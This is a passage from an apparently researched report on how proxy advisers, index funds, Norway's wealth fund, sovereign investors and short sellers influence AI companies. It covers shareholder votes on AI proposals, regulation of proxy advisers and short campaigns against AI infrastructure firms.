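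The SEC had already lost a simpler way to regulate advisers. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Decision Limits SEC Regulatory Reach Over Proxy Advisory Firms* explains that a federal appeals court held on 1 July 2025 that voting advice is not proxy "solicitation", the activity that Section 14(a) lets the SEC regulate. The SEC turned instead to the law on investment advisers, under which ISS is registered. SEC staff began an examination in March 2026 and asked ISS for its recommendations, its clients' names and their votes. ESG Today's *SEC Sues Proxy Advisor ISS for Client, Recommendation and Voting Data* reports that ISS provided samples but called the full request, covering July 2024 to February 2026, too burdensome.

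The SEC (2026) went to court on 4 September to obtain ISS's client voting data, but said it had not concluded that anyone had broken the law. ISS objected to handing over "millions of lines of data" in *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (ISS STOXX, 2026), and lost on 24 November. According to Perera's *SEC Can Get Proxy Adviser's Client Voting Data, Judge Says* (2026), the judge found that the First Amendment doesn't protect ISS's client relationships and that ISS hadn't shown political retaliation. A fund manager who knows that the SEC can compare its votes with ISS's advice may now hesitate to follow that advice against a company's board.

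| Other measures | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laws in Indiana, Kansas and Oklahoma | Federal judges have blocked them for now |
| Kentucky's law | The advisers have challenged it in court |
| State lawsuits over the advice itself | Florida sued in November 2025 and four states sued in May 2026; A&O Shearman reports no final ruling |
| Federal Trade Commission antitrust investigation | Opened in November 2025; A&O Shearman reports no outcome |
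| Labor Department guidance, April 2026 | Advisers may owe a legal duty of loyalty and prudence to members of private pension plans |
| Justice Department antitrust letter of 1987 | The department withdrew its assurance to ISS on 5 August 2026, without finding a violation |

### The complaints and the replies

ISS and Glass Lewis have more than 90 percent of the market. When it withdrew its letter, the Justice Department argued that this share gives them "tremendous influence" over American companies. But it accepted that voting on an adviser's recommendation raises no antitrust concern, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance For Proxy Advisory Industry*. The main antitrust question is therefore how the firms behave towards each other and towards competitors. Florida accuses them of coordinating on environmental and diversity policies.

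The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. ISS sells voting advice to investors and consulting to the companies whose shares they hold, so a company might hire it in the hope of more favorable recommendations. ISS says it keeps the two businesses separate. When both advisers opposed Exxon Mobil's move to Texas, the company alleged a different conflict because they were suing the Texas attorney general. The advisers said they opposed the move because Exxon's board could later restrict shareholders' rights without their approval.

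The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns most of ISS, and Glass Lewis has Canadian owners, but this does not show why the firms' advice would be bad for American shareholders. Foreign ownership also explains little about the advice itself, since ISS became less supportive of environmental and social proposals while its majority owner stayed the same.

That decline also weakens the charge that the advisers put politics before returns. In the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues World’s Largest Proxy Advisory Firm*, Paxton accuses ISS of pushing "woke ideology" and giving terrible financial advice as a result. His description fits ISS's record in 2021 better than in 2026, when it opposed every diversity proposal. The SEC argues more carefully that it may investigate whether a political aim drives advice "to the detriment of its clients' interests", as quoted in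 Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026). Answering that question requires evidence about particular recommendations.

Investor groups such as CII reply that funds hire advisers voluntarily, mostly for research, and that large funds vote by their own guidelines. A pension fund that wants AI companies to report on human rights can choose a voting policy that supports such reporting. This argument is weaker for a small fund that accepts the default policy and never reviews it.

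### Glass Lewis's four opinions and the funds that left

Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single house recommendation. From September 2027 it would offer four perspectives, described in Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework*:

- *Business Fundamentals* gives boards more leeway on governance if shareholder returns have been strong.
- *Foundational Governance* applies core governance standards to protect long-term value.
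- *Global Stewardship* adds scrutiny of sustainability risks that could affect a company's finances.
- *Sustainability Focused* also considers risks that may matter only later, or across an investor's whole portfolio.

Glass Lewis is keeping its current benchmark for the 2027 season and took comments on the new plan until 16 October 2026. It attributes the change to growing differences between investors, especially between Americans and Europeans, and to AI that makes custom policies cheaper. The consultancy Meridian expects little effect on pay votes and director elections because clients' votes already reflect these differences.

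A proposal on catastrophic AI risk would fit the last perspective best, since an AI disaster could hurt a pension fund's other holdings. The same proposal might get little support under Business Fundamentals if the developer's shares had done well.

J.P. Morgan's asset management business announced in January 2026 that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for American votes and instead use an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. Carter and colleagues name Wells Fargo as another user of AI voting tools. These systems can summarise thousands of proxy statements, but somebody still has to decide what the fund wants. They also create a new conflict of interest, since a fund could use a model made by Google or Anthropic to help it vote at Alphabet or Anthropic.

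Investment managers could also vote less. Willkie's *Proxy Voting Advisors Under Pressure* (2026) describes a speech in which a senior SEC official, Brian Daly, discussed whether managers must vote their clients' shares at all. Lower turnout helps founders by increasing their share of the votes cast. If outside shareholders had cast a tenth fewer votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, Zuckerberg's share would have risen from 69 to 71 percent.

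### The index funds' retreat

The largest index fund managers have their own voting teams, so their falling support for environmental and social proposals matters separately from the advisers' troubles. BlackRock supported 47 percent of such proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4 percent three years later. Vanguard supported none of roughly 400 at American companies in its 2024 review. BlackRock said that many proposals had become too prescriptive or lacked economic merit, and that companies had often already met the request. Critics attribute the decline to Republican pressure. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the voting totals.

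Suppose three index managers cast 20 percent of the votes at a company, and a quarter of the remaining votes favour an AI proposal. The proposal gets 20 percent of the total vote if all three managers oppose it and 40 percent if all three support it. No adviser's recommendation in the table above made a difference on that scale.

The same managers still oppose boards on shareholder rights. Cooley found that BlackRock supported 25 percent of the 2024 and 2025 proposals to move a company's legal home to Nevada, Vanguard 17 percent and State Street none. They may therefore be more open to an AI proposal about the board's accountability than to one about AI's effects on society, though the weak vote on Alphabet's audit committee shows that labeling a proposal as governance isn't enough to win support.

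Index managers have also begun to split their voting teams and offer "pass-through" voting, which lets investors in a fund choose how the manager votes their portion. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* lists both among the changes making voting results harder to predict. BlackRock's pass-through options include ISS and Glass Lewis policies, so pass-through voting could return some influence to the advisers.

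### Automatic votes for small holders

Exxon launched a programme that lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Westcott puts the extra retail participation at about 3 percent of the company's shares. ISS backed a proposal from New York City's pension funds to add other voting options, which got 23.5 percent support.

In May 2026, the Texas Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve a broader scheme. Its member brokers would vote the shares of small holders who send no instructions in the same proportions as the votes of those who do. Brokers can't currently vote such shares on AI proposals.

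Neither scheme would change the result of a vote on an AI proposal very much. If shareholders vote 800 of a company's 1,000 shares, and 160 of those are for a proposal, it receives 20 percent support.

- If an Exxon-style programme adds 30 votes against, support falls to 160 ÷ 830, or 19.3 percent.
- If brokers instead vote 100 silent shares, and only a tenth of participating small holders favour the proposal, support falls to 170 ÷ 900, or 18.9 percent.

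A drop of about one percentage point matters mainly when a proposal is close to a resubmission threshold or a majority. It could also decide a close board election.

### AI proposals lose less than hedge funds do

If proxy advisers lost all their influence, AI proposals that ISS backs would probably lose several percentage points of support, and those it opposes might gain a few. None would have passed anyway. Losing the advisers' research may matter more, because a small fund without an adviser would be more likely to vote with the board than to read a filing about training data.

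Weaker advisers would also make it harder for investors to punish directors who keep AI proposals off the ballot, though campaigns against directors already achieve little without ISS's support. In 2026 the union-backed SOC Investment Group opposed four Amazon directors over excluded proposals, including one on responsible AI. ISS sided with the directors, and Westcott reports that they received 90 to 94 percent of the vote.

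A hedge fund has more at stake, because board contests are often close and each switched vote changes the margin by two. If a recommendation moves 8 percent of the votes from the company's candidate to the fund's, a 54–46 defeat becomes a 54–46 win. In 2025 ISS advised Core Scientific's shareholders to reject the sale to CoreWeave, and they did. But in 2024 the activist Nelson Peltz lost his bid for a seat on Disney's board, with ISS backing him and Glass Lewis backing the company.

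With four Glass Lewis perspectives, split index teams and private AI tools, an activist would have to win over more decision-makers one at a time. A rich fund such as Elliott can more easily afford the meetings this requires than a first-time activist. At Microsoft or Amazon, where a contest is possible, this would probably favour the board or a very large fund. The advisers already had less influence at the newly listed labs. Cooley found that ISS opposed 36.2 percent of director candidates at companies that had gone public since 2016, yet candidates at those companies averaged nearly 93 percent support.

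## Private engagement by large investors and sovereign funds

Large investors do most of their persuading in private meetings. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's $2.1 trillion oil fund, publishes more than most about what it asks of companies and how it votes. It owns shares in about 7,200 companies, according to ThePrint, including roughly 1 percent of each of the largest American technology groups. In its report for 2025, NBIM counts 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies.

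### From a written expectation to a sale

NBIM publishes what it expects of company boards, then discusses those expectations in meetings. If that fails, it can vote against the company, state its concerns publicly and finally sell its shares, as its *Sustainability due diligence* explains.

Talks sometimes have a deadline. In 2024 the fund's overseers allowed up to two years for talks with two related French companies, Bolloré and Compagnie de l'Odet, about sexual violence and labour abuses. The attempts failed, and the fund excluded both companies in 2025. Talks with Shell about oil spills in the Niger Delta began in 2013 with an original limit of five to ten years, and ended in 2025, when Shell sold its onshore business there. An AI developer may release several new models in a year, so even two years is a long time for talks with one.

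Few cases get as far as a vote against directors. NBIM voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and opposed at least one director over sustainability risks at 35 companies. Twenty-eight of these cases involved environmental failures and seven involved social failures, the category that would include most harm from AI. NBIM also sold its holdings in 58 companies that it considered too risky.

### What a fund can threaten if it cannot leave

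Unlike an index fund, NBIM can sell a company's shares in protest, within limits on how far its returns may differ from its benchmark's. But Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), a newsletter for funds that own most of the market, points out that when such a fund sells a badly run company, it has to buy more of the others, which still suffer the harm that company causes. A fund that sold Alphabet because it feared a dangerous model would still own the banks and insurers that the model might damage.

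Selling shares in a very large company is also a financial risk. Another issue of Universal Asset Owners (2026) puts NBIM's Alphabet stake at $50.5 billion, about 3 percent of the fund's shareholdings. If NBIM sold the stake, spread the money across its other shares, and Alphabet then beat them by 20 percentage points in a year, the fund's return on shares would be 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points, lower than if it had kept the stake. By comparison, all its risk-based sales together cost it 0.04 points in 2025.

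Politics makes such a sale even less likely. The fund's move to sell its shares in Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, caused a backlash in 2025. That November, Norway's government suspended new ethics-based exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules, with a report due by 15 October 2026. Three days after that deadline, Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, argued that Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies may in practice be largely safe from divestment.

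A fund's threat is more believable if it costs little to carry out. Voting against a director costs a fund almost nothing, apart from some income it could have earned by lending the shares, and the fund can do it again the next year. NBIM publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which gives other investors time to copy them. Nobody knows how many do, and NBIM is working with researchers in Lausanne to find out.

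Founders' extra votes weaken this threat. The table compares NBIM's stake in each company with its share of the votes, using figures from the two newsletters.

| Company | Shares owned | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | 0.52% |
| Meta | 1.19% | 0.54% |
| SpaceX | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Directors at Apple, Microsoft or Amazon have some reason to keep a 1 percent shareholder satisfied, because they may need its votes if a hedge fund nominates rival candidates, but Zuckerberg and Musk don't need those votes.

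### What NBIM asks of AI developers

NBIM published its view on AI in August 2023. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, was at least as keen for companies to use AI as to use it carefully, and told Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) that any that ignored it would be "complete morons". Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, place a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems. They make three main requests:

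- **Boards** should have enough expertise to oversee AI, and should supervise a company policy that follows international human rights standards.
- **Transparency** means explaining how the company designed, trained and tested its systems and how they fit human values and intentions. Auditors or regulators should get enough information to check.
- **Risk management** should cover the consequences if a system fails, keep humans in control, and add safeguards where a system could do especially severe harm. Outsiders should audit both the systems and the risk process regularly.

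The third request comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than any AI proposal that has reached a vote at the five largest technology companies. But it doesn't specify any tests or a danger level at which a developer should stop. A developer could plausibly claim to meet it by hiring an auditor of its own choice. NBIM appears not to have revised the text since, although *Consumer interests* (2023) added responsible AI to one of NBIM's formal sets of expectations.

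Norway's wealth fund sent its view on AI to the boards of its 60 largest holdings. Carine Smith Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, said that in meetings with technology companies it asks, "Is the board involved? Do you have a proper policy on AI?" (Cyprus Mail, *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says*, 2024). Any large developer can say yes to both questions, but it would be harder to answer who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has.

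NBIM's *Thematic dialogues 2024* lists continuing talks about responsible AI with 15 technology and consumer companies. The 2025 report gives little sign of what such talks achieved. It counts meetings under 21 headings, none of which is AI, though AI may have come up under several of them. Capital management came up in 863 meetings and data privacy in 16.

NBIM has tested its climate talks more carefully. It compared 59 companies that it had asked to adopt a net zero target with two groups of similar companies that it hadn't approached. Ten of the 59, about 17 percent, set a science-based target, a higher rate than in either comparison group. Ten is a small number, and NBIM may have approached the companies most open to persuasion, but the comparison is better evidence than a count of meetings. The fund has published no comparable test for AI.

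NBIM is also a customer of the industry. About half of its 700 employees build their own tools with Anthropic's Claude, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). This should help them ask better questions about AI, though it also gives the fund another reason to want the products to keep improving.

### How NBIM has voted on AI

When deciding whether to support a shareholder proposal, NBIM considers whether the issue is material to the company, how prescriptive the request is, and the request's scope. One of its managers told Reuters that, as a result, it often rejects proposals whose wording matches its own expectations (TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*).

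NBIM's votes on AI proposals have been mixed. Before Apple's 2024 meeting, it said it would support the AFL-CIO funds' request for a report on AI. At Microsoft's meeting that December, it opposed a request for a report on AI tools for oil and gas production, saying the proposal did not address a material risk for the sector, but apparently supported one for a report on AI misinformation. A year later, it backed the proposal on Microsoft's data operations in human rights hotspots and opposed Satya Nadella's re-election as chair. The vote against Nadella had little to do with AI, because NBIM prefers companies to separate the roles of chair and chief executive. It opposed chairs at 339 American companies in 2025.

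In June 2026 NBIM supported a proposal that Alphabet report on how governments might use its cloud and AI services for surveillance and censorship. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management had asked to meet Alphabet's managers about it. They wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Azzad Asset Management, a member of the group, made the financial argument that such contracts could put off talented recruits. The proposal received 6 percent of the vote, and NBIM's votes probably made up about a tenth of that.

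NBIM also backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta in 2026, and all three at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces. It thought Palantir's disclosure on human rights fell short, but its voting record, *Vår stemmegivning*, shows that it voted for every Palantir director at the same meeting, including the founders Alexander Karp and Peter Thiel. Investor Advocates for Social Justice quotes one filer's claim that 56 percent of Palantir's non-insider investors voted for the proposal for a human rights impact assessment.

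The Norwegian broadcaster NRK examined NBIM's votes on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. It concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, especially when the board opposed them. Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg* reports that some of these proposals asked for information about AI ethics and risk. MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026) reports that, overall, NBIM supported 89.8 percent of boards' proposals and opposed 54.6 percent of shareholders' proposals. Smith Ihenacho replied that boards know their companies best, and that shareholder proposals can be too detailed or serve particular interests.

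NBIM has also become harder to persuade. IPE (2026) reports that it supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. The number on the ballot fell from 472 to 316, so its support rate dropped from about 34 to 23 percent. At the 2024 rate, it would have supported 107 proposals in 2025. Fewer proposals therefore account for 53 of the 87-vote decline, and the lower support rate accounts for the other 34.

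NBIM is right that voting on a badly written proposal is a crude way to communicate. But its preference for dialogue would be more convincing if companies that ignored its AI expectations could expect to lose its votes for their directors, and nothing in these cases suggests that they could.

### Other investors and the coalition on ethical AI

Few investors have yet published what they expect of companies on AI. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey of investors' voting policies and demands, calls the investors it covers "first movers". The British asset manager Legal & General has published expectations on governance, risk management and transparency, and said it would support the 2024 proposal at Apple. Smaller investors can take questions from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an investor body's guide to discussing AI with companies.

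Many investors act through a coalition instead. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, launched one in September 2022, led by the fund managers Fidelity International and Boston Common. The 29 financial institutions involved had $6.3 trillion in assets (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2022). By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil society groups, according to the alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*.

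These totals overstate a coalition's power because they count everything its members manage. The investors in the Zevin group manage $1.15 trillion but directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet, or 0.05 percent of the company.

The coalition started with a modest aim, when 20 of 150 digital technology companies had published principles for ethical AI (World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*). In February 2024 it reported "some progress" (World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024)). It then asked for more, including evidence of how companies apply their principles to products and assess the effects on human rights, and extended its campaign to all 200 companies in the Alliance's ranking (World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024)). Sustainable Investor reports that a later review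 of the 200 still found little published about human rights assessments. The coalition won a 2025 award from the investor network PRI (2025) for its work on human rights.

A large rise in the number of companies with principles would not show that the coalition caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and governments, customers and journalists began asking companies about AI. The larger sample also inflates the count. If 20 of 150 companies have principles, the same rate among 200 companies would give about 27, an increase of seven without any company changing its behaviour.

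The coalition could use NBIM's climate test to estimate its own effect. Suppose it had approached 40 companies that had published no principles and 12 then published some, while 8 of 40 similar companies published some without being approached. The best estimate of the coalition's effect would be four additional companies. The coalition lost its most obvious comparison group when it extended the campaign to all 200 companies, though it could still compare companies over the first 17 months.

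Publishing AI principles is also a weak test of a company's conduct. Google has had AI principles since 2018, but in 2025 it replaced its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a general commitment to responsible development. A count of companies with principles would include Google before and after that change.

### What a 5 percent holder may say to a board

American securities law discourages the largest investors from using deadlines and threats. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares must switch from the short Schedule 13G to the longer Schedule 13D, which activists use, if it tries to change or influence control of the company. Ropes & Gray (2025) explain that SEC staff had often let investors keep using the short form while they discussed environmental and social topics with companies.

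*Under Pressure* (Gez, Levi and colleagues) describes how, on 11 February 2025, SEC staff narrowed the engagement allowed to investors who report their holdings on the short-form Schedule 13G. An investor may still tell a company its views and how they may affect its votes. But if it presses for a specific change, for example by making its support for directors conditional on that change, it may lose the right to use the short form (BCLP's *Shareholder engagement by investors may trigger requirement to convert from Schedule 13G* (2025)).

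An index manager can say that it generally opposes directors who supervise AI badly. But if it threatens to withhold its votes unless a developer publishes its safety tests by March, it risks having to file as an activist. A manager with 5 percent stakes in thousands of companies has good reason to avoid that.

The SEC staff's Schedule 13G guidance arrived at the busiest time for engagement meetings and drew a swift response, according to Cooley (2025). FGS Global's *Navigating new SEC guidance for Schedule 13G* reports that large index funds changed how they conduct these meetings, even though an SEC official tried to reassure them in March. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that boards would face less pressure but also get less useful feedback. A board might then lose votes without a clear warning from investors.

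The rule restrains the investors with the most votes. BlackRock, which holds more than 5 percent of Alphabet, has to be careful about what it says to the company, while NBIM and the Zevin group are far below the threshold, even combined. A coalition with larger holdings could cross it if its members agreed to act as a group. NBIM avoids the problem by refusing to coordinate its votes or investment decisions with other investors.

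### Antitrust and a shared demand to slow down

Investors who coordinate also risk antitrust claims. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal producers and their membership of climate coalitions to reduce coal output and raise prices. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

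A coalition that asks each AI developer to publish its principles runs little risk under that theory, because disclosure doesn't restrict output. A joint demand that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta train their next models more slowly would look much more like the coal case. Investors who think competition between labs is the main danger would gain most from such a demand, but the coal lawsuit gives them a strong reason not to make it.

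### Sovereign funds that bought before the listing

Some sovereign funds bought stakes in frontier labs while the labs were still private. GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, was one of six co-leaders of the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May. Singapore's state investment company Temasek and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX also took part. Altimeter, which had urged Meta to cut costs in 2022, was one of the four lead investors.

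An investor in a private round can negotiate its contract before it invests, which a buyer of listed shares can't do. It could ask for regular reports on safety tests, or for notice before the lab weakens a safety policy. The contracts are private, so it is unknown whether any sovereign fund asked for such terms. Anthropic had annualised revenue above $47 billion and many willing investors, so it could probably have refused such a request.

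In the announcement, Anthropic said the money would help pay for safety and interpretability research. Four investors gave statements praising growth, technical progress and the company's culture, but none mentioned safety. GIC did not give a statement. When it led the previous round with Coatue in February, its head of private equity praised Anthropic for setting a standard on safety as well as performance, but this did not commit GIC or Anthropic to anything.

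In a 2025 memo to staff, published by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that Gulf investors could gain some soft power over the company through the prospect of money in later funding rounds. He wanted their investment to be purely financial. A sovereign fund investing on those terms has little say over safety, but it also can't press the lab to serve its government's interests.

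These funds have a financial reason to care about safety because they invest for decades. MGX has also put money into OpenAI and xAI, so it gains less than a single lab's founders do when one lab overtakes another. NBIM has a similar interest because it owns shares across most of the market, but it invests in listed shares, so it could not bargain over terms in Anthropic's private rounds.

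## Short sellers and what they bring to light

Long-term holders such as NBIM keep most of their criticism private, partly because a public dispute could lower the value of shares they plan to keep. An activist short seller profits when the share price falls, so it publishes the worst it can find. The profit motive gives it a reason to read customs records and court files that few other investors would bother with, but also to exaggerate.

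### How a short campaign works

A short seller's campaign starts with research. Hindenburg Research, a New York firm that closed in 2025, spent three months investigating Super Micro Computer, which builds servers for AI. It interviewed former senior employees and went through lawsuits and customs records, according to a summary on Hedge Fund Alpha.

The short seller then borrows shares through a broker, often from a large fund and always for a fee, and sells them before publishing its report. If the price drops, it may buy them back within hours. The company may deny the report's claims, investors who lost money may sue the company, and regulators may open an inquiry. These disputes and inquiries can take years, and the short seller has usually closed its trade by the time they are resolved.

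Anthropic's recent share prices can show what such a trade might earn. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and were down to $82.78 in early trading on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Someone who borrowed 10,000 shares and sold them at the opening price would have received $1,115,000. The assumed borrowing fee is 50 percent of that amount per year, which is high but possible when shares are scarce.

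| What the price does | Gain or loss on the shares | Borrowing fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to $82.78 in five days | +$287,200 | $7,637 | +$279,563 |
| Falls to $82.78 over a year | +$287,200 | $557,500 | −$270,300 |
| Doubles to $223 over a year | −$1,115,000 | $557,500 | −$1,672,500 |

A fall in price that makes a short seller money over five days can lose money over a year, because the fee for borrowing the shares keeps adding up. The possible gain is limited, since a share can't fall below zero, but the possible loss is unlimited. If the price rises, the broker will demand more cash as security, and the lender can usually ask for its shares back, even at a bad time for the short seller. Short sellers therefore prefer claims that will move the price soon.

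Shorting Anthropic may have been impossible in practice. Dan Niles, a technology investor, told CNBC that he tried just after the company's IPO and found no shares to borrow (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*). Borrowing may get easier after 15 December, when roughly 300 million more shares become tradable, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. No activist short seller appears to have published a report on Anthropic by early December.

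SpaceX attracted short sellers quickly. By late July 2026 they had sold 219.3 million borrowed shares, about 34 percent of those free to trade, and 95 percent of the shares available to borrow were out on loan. Asianet Newsable's *Chamath Palihapitiya Draws Parallel Between SpaceX Short Sellers And Early Tesla Bears* mentions worries about the valuation, the cash SpaceX was using up and the number of shares about to come onto the market. Short sellers can bet against a company without investigating it, and most publish nothing. Those who bet against Musk's car company, Tesla, lost more than $40 billion on paper in 2020 alone.

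### Super Micro and the late annual report

On 27 August 2024 Hindenburg published a 19,000-word report (Fortune, 2024) accusing Super Micro of manipulating its accounts, hiding deals with related parties (businesses tied to its insiders) and breaching export controls. The shares closed down only 2.64 percent. The next day Super Micro announced that its annual report would be late, and the shares fell 19 percent, CMC Markets reports. The company said its managers needed more time to assess internal financial controls (ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*). The company's short notice did far more damage than Hindenburg's report, though it must have looked worse for coming a day later.

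In October 2024 Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned, saying it could no longer rely on what managers told it. A special committee of the board then reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. Super Micro filed its late accounts in February 2025 without restating earlier years, but it admitted material weaknesses in its controls, which seemed to support part of Hindenburg's report.

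In a filing on 6 November 2026, Super Micro acknowledged an SEC subpoena on matters that Hindenburg had raised first, according to Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects*. Federal prosecutors have also charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. They haven't charged Super Micro itself. Hindenburg's export claims mainly concerned Russia, so the charges support its general claim of weak controls but don't confirm its specific accusation.

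Hindenburg had a clearer success that same week with iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training staff. Hindenburg questioned whether most of the company's revenue was real, and iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year. Schwartz (2024) covered both attacks in *Short seller Hindenburg takes aim at AI hype, sinks two companies’ stocks*.

### Accusations that nobody has proved

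C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, faced three attacks in six weeks in early 2023. Spruce Point Capital raised doubts in February about Baker Hughes, an oil services company that was both C3 AI's largest customer and a related party. Kerrisdale Capital published a 27-page report on 6 March and in April sent a seven-page letter to C3 AI's auditor, Deloitte, copying the SEC (Nanalyze's *C3 Stock Falls on Accounting Challenges* (2023)). One of Kerrisdale's complaints was a jump in unbilled receivables, which are sales a company has recorded but not yet invoiced. Such a jump can mean a company is counting revenue too early, but it can also come from ordinary long contracts.

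C3 AI's shares fell 26 percent on the day of Kerrisdale's letter and 38 percent over two days. The company replied that Kerrisdale had misunderstood American accounting rules and that its auditor had given the accounts a clean opinion. This was only a partial answer, since Kerrisdale was asking that auditor to look again. In Bloomberg's *C3.ai CEO Calls Short-Seller Report ‘Stock Price Manipulation’* (2023), chief executive Tom Siebel said the letter contained "not a word of truth". No restatement or official finding against those accounts appears to have followed. The shares had recovered the whole loss by the end of May, but enthusiasm for AI was lifting most similar companies, so the recovery doesn't settle who was right.

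In February 2024, Wolfpack Research criticized Innodata, which prepares data for training AI models. Karaahmetovic reports that, according to Wolfpack, Innodata had spent just $4.4 million on research and development in five years, and in 2023 had spent less on research and development than on press releases about its AI. A former employee called the technology "smoke and mirrors". The shares dropped more than 30 percent, and an investor sued the company that month on behalf of other shareholders (Law360 (2024)). Innodata disputed the lawsuit's claims.

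The SEC and the Justice Department both opened inquiries. Innodata received a grand jury subpoena on 7 August 2024, a day before it published quarterly results, but disclosed it only in the following quarter's report. Another short seller, J Capital, pointed out the delay in *Innodata (INOD) Finally Reveals SEC and DOJ Investigations*, a post on Hedge Fund Alpha. Neither agency appears to have published a finding that settles the matter.

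Innodata's shares still at least doubled in 2024, and Dranishnikova notes that the company had agreements with five of the seven largest American technology companies. Wolfpack may have been right that Innodata's business was mostly people labelling data by hand, but wrong about the share price, because AI developers turned out to want that service badly.

Wolfpack had a similar experience with Applied Digital, a data-centre company. Applied Digital's chief executive posted in 2023 that it had ordered 26,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each, for a total of just over $1 billion. Institutional Investor (2023) reported that Wolfpack's founder, Dan David, called the company "an embarrassing and predictable stock promotion". Two years later, Applied Digital leased data centres to CoreWeave, and its shares rose far above their 2023 price.

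### CoreWeave, Chanos and Burry on the life of a chip

Kerrisdale's September 2025 campaign against CoreWeave was mostly about the company's valuation. CoreWeave was worth about $75 billion, and its shares traded at nearly three times their IPO price of five months earlier. Kerrisdale called it "the poster child of the AI infrastructure bubble" in a summary published by Hedge Fund Alpha (*CoreWeave Inc (CRWV)*). But the shares rose the day the report came out, because CoreWeave had just announced a deal giving Nvidia access to any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell (*CoreWeave shares rise despite Kerrisdale Capital short report* (2025)).

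Jim Chanos, the short seller best known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, focused on what CoreWeave earned from its chips. According to Stocktwits, he calculated that the company earned no return on the $19.1 billion of capital it was using, assuming the chips depreciated over the longest life its chief executive had suggested.

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. In November 2025, Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the large cloud companies of overstating that period to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

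Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips at the start of every year. The table compares its annual depreciation if it assumes the chips last three years and if it assumes they last six.

| Year | Three-year life | Six-year life | Extra profit reported with the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2 | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
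| 4 | $10 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $8.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 6 | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |

The company spends the same cash in both cases, and if its spending stays constant, its annual profit is also the same by the sixth year. But by then the longer assumed life has added a total of $15 billion to reported profits. If the chips actually wear out or become obsolete after three years, the balance sheet includes $15 billion of useless equipment that the company will have to write off. A company that raises its spending every year, as the AI developers have, can delay the write-off longer.

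Nvidia told analysts that customers assume its chips will last four to six years because older chips stay in use that long. Jassy has said something similar about Amazon's servers. CoreWeave said that when contracts for a group of its Nvidia H100 chips expired, the customer renewed at a price within 5 percent of the original. Chanos answered that CoreWeave's profit margins were shrinking anyway. Burry can point to Amazon, which in 2025 cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. An H100 bought in early 2023 will not be six years old until 2029, so nobody can yet know who is right.

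Chanos also objects to how the industry finances itself. Nvidia invests in loss-making companies that then buy its chips, so some of the demand for chips depends on Nvidia's own money. Nvidia replied that such investments are small compared with its revenue.

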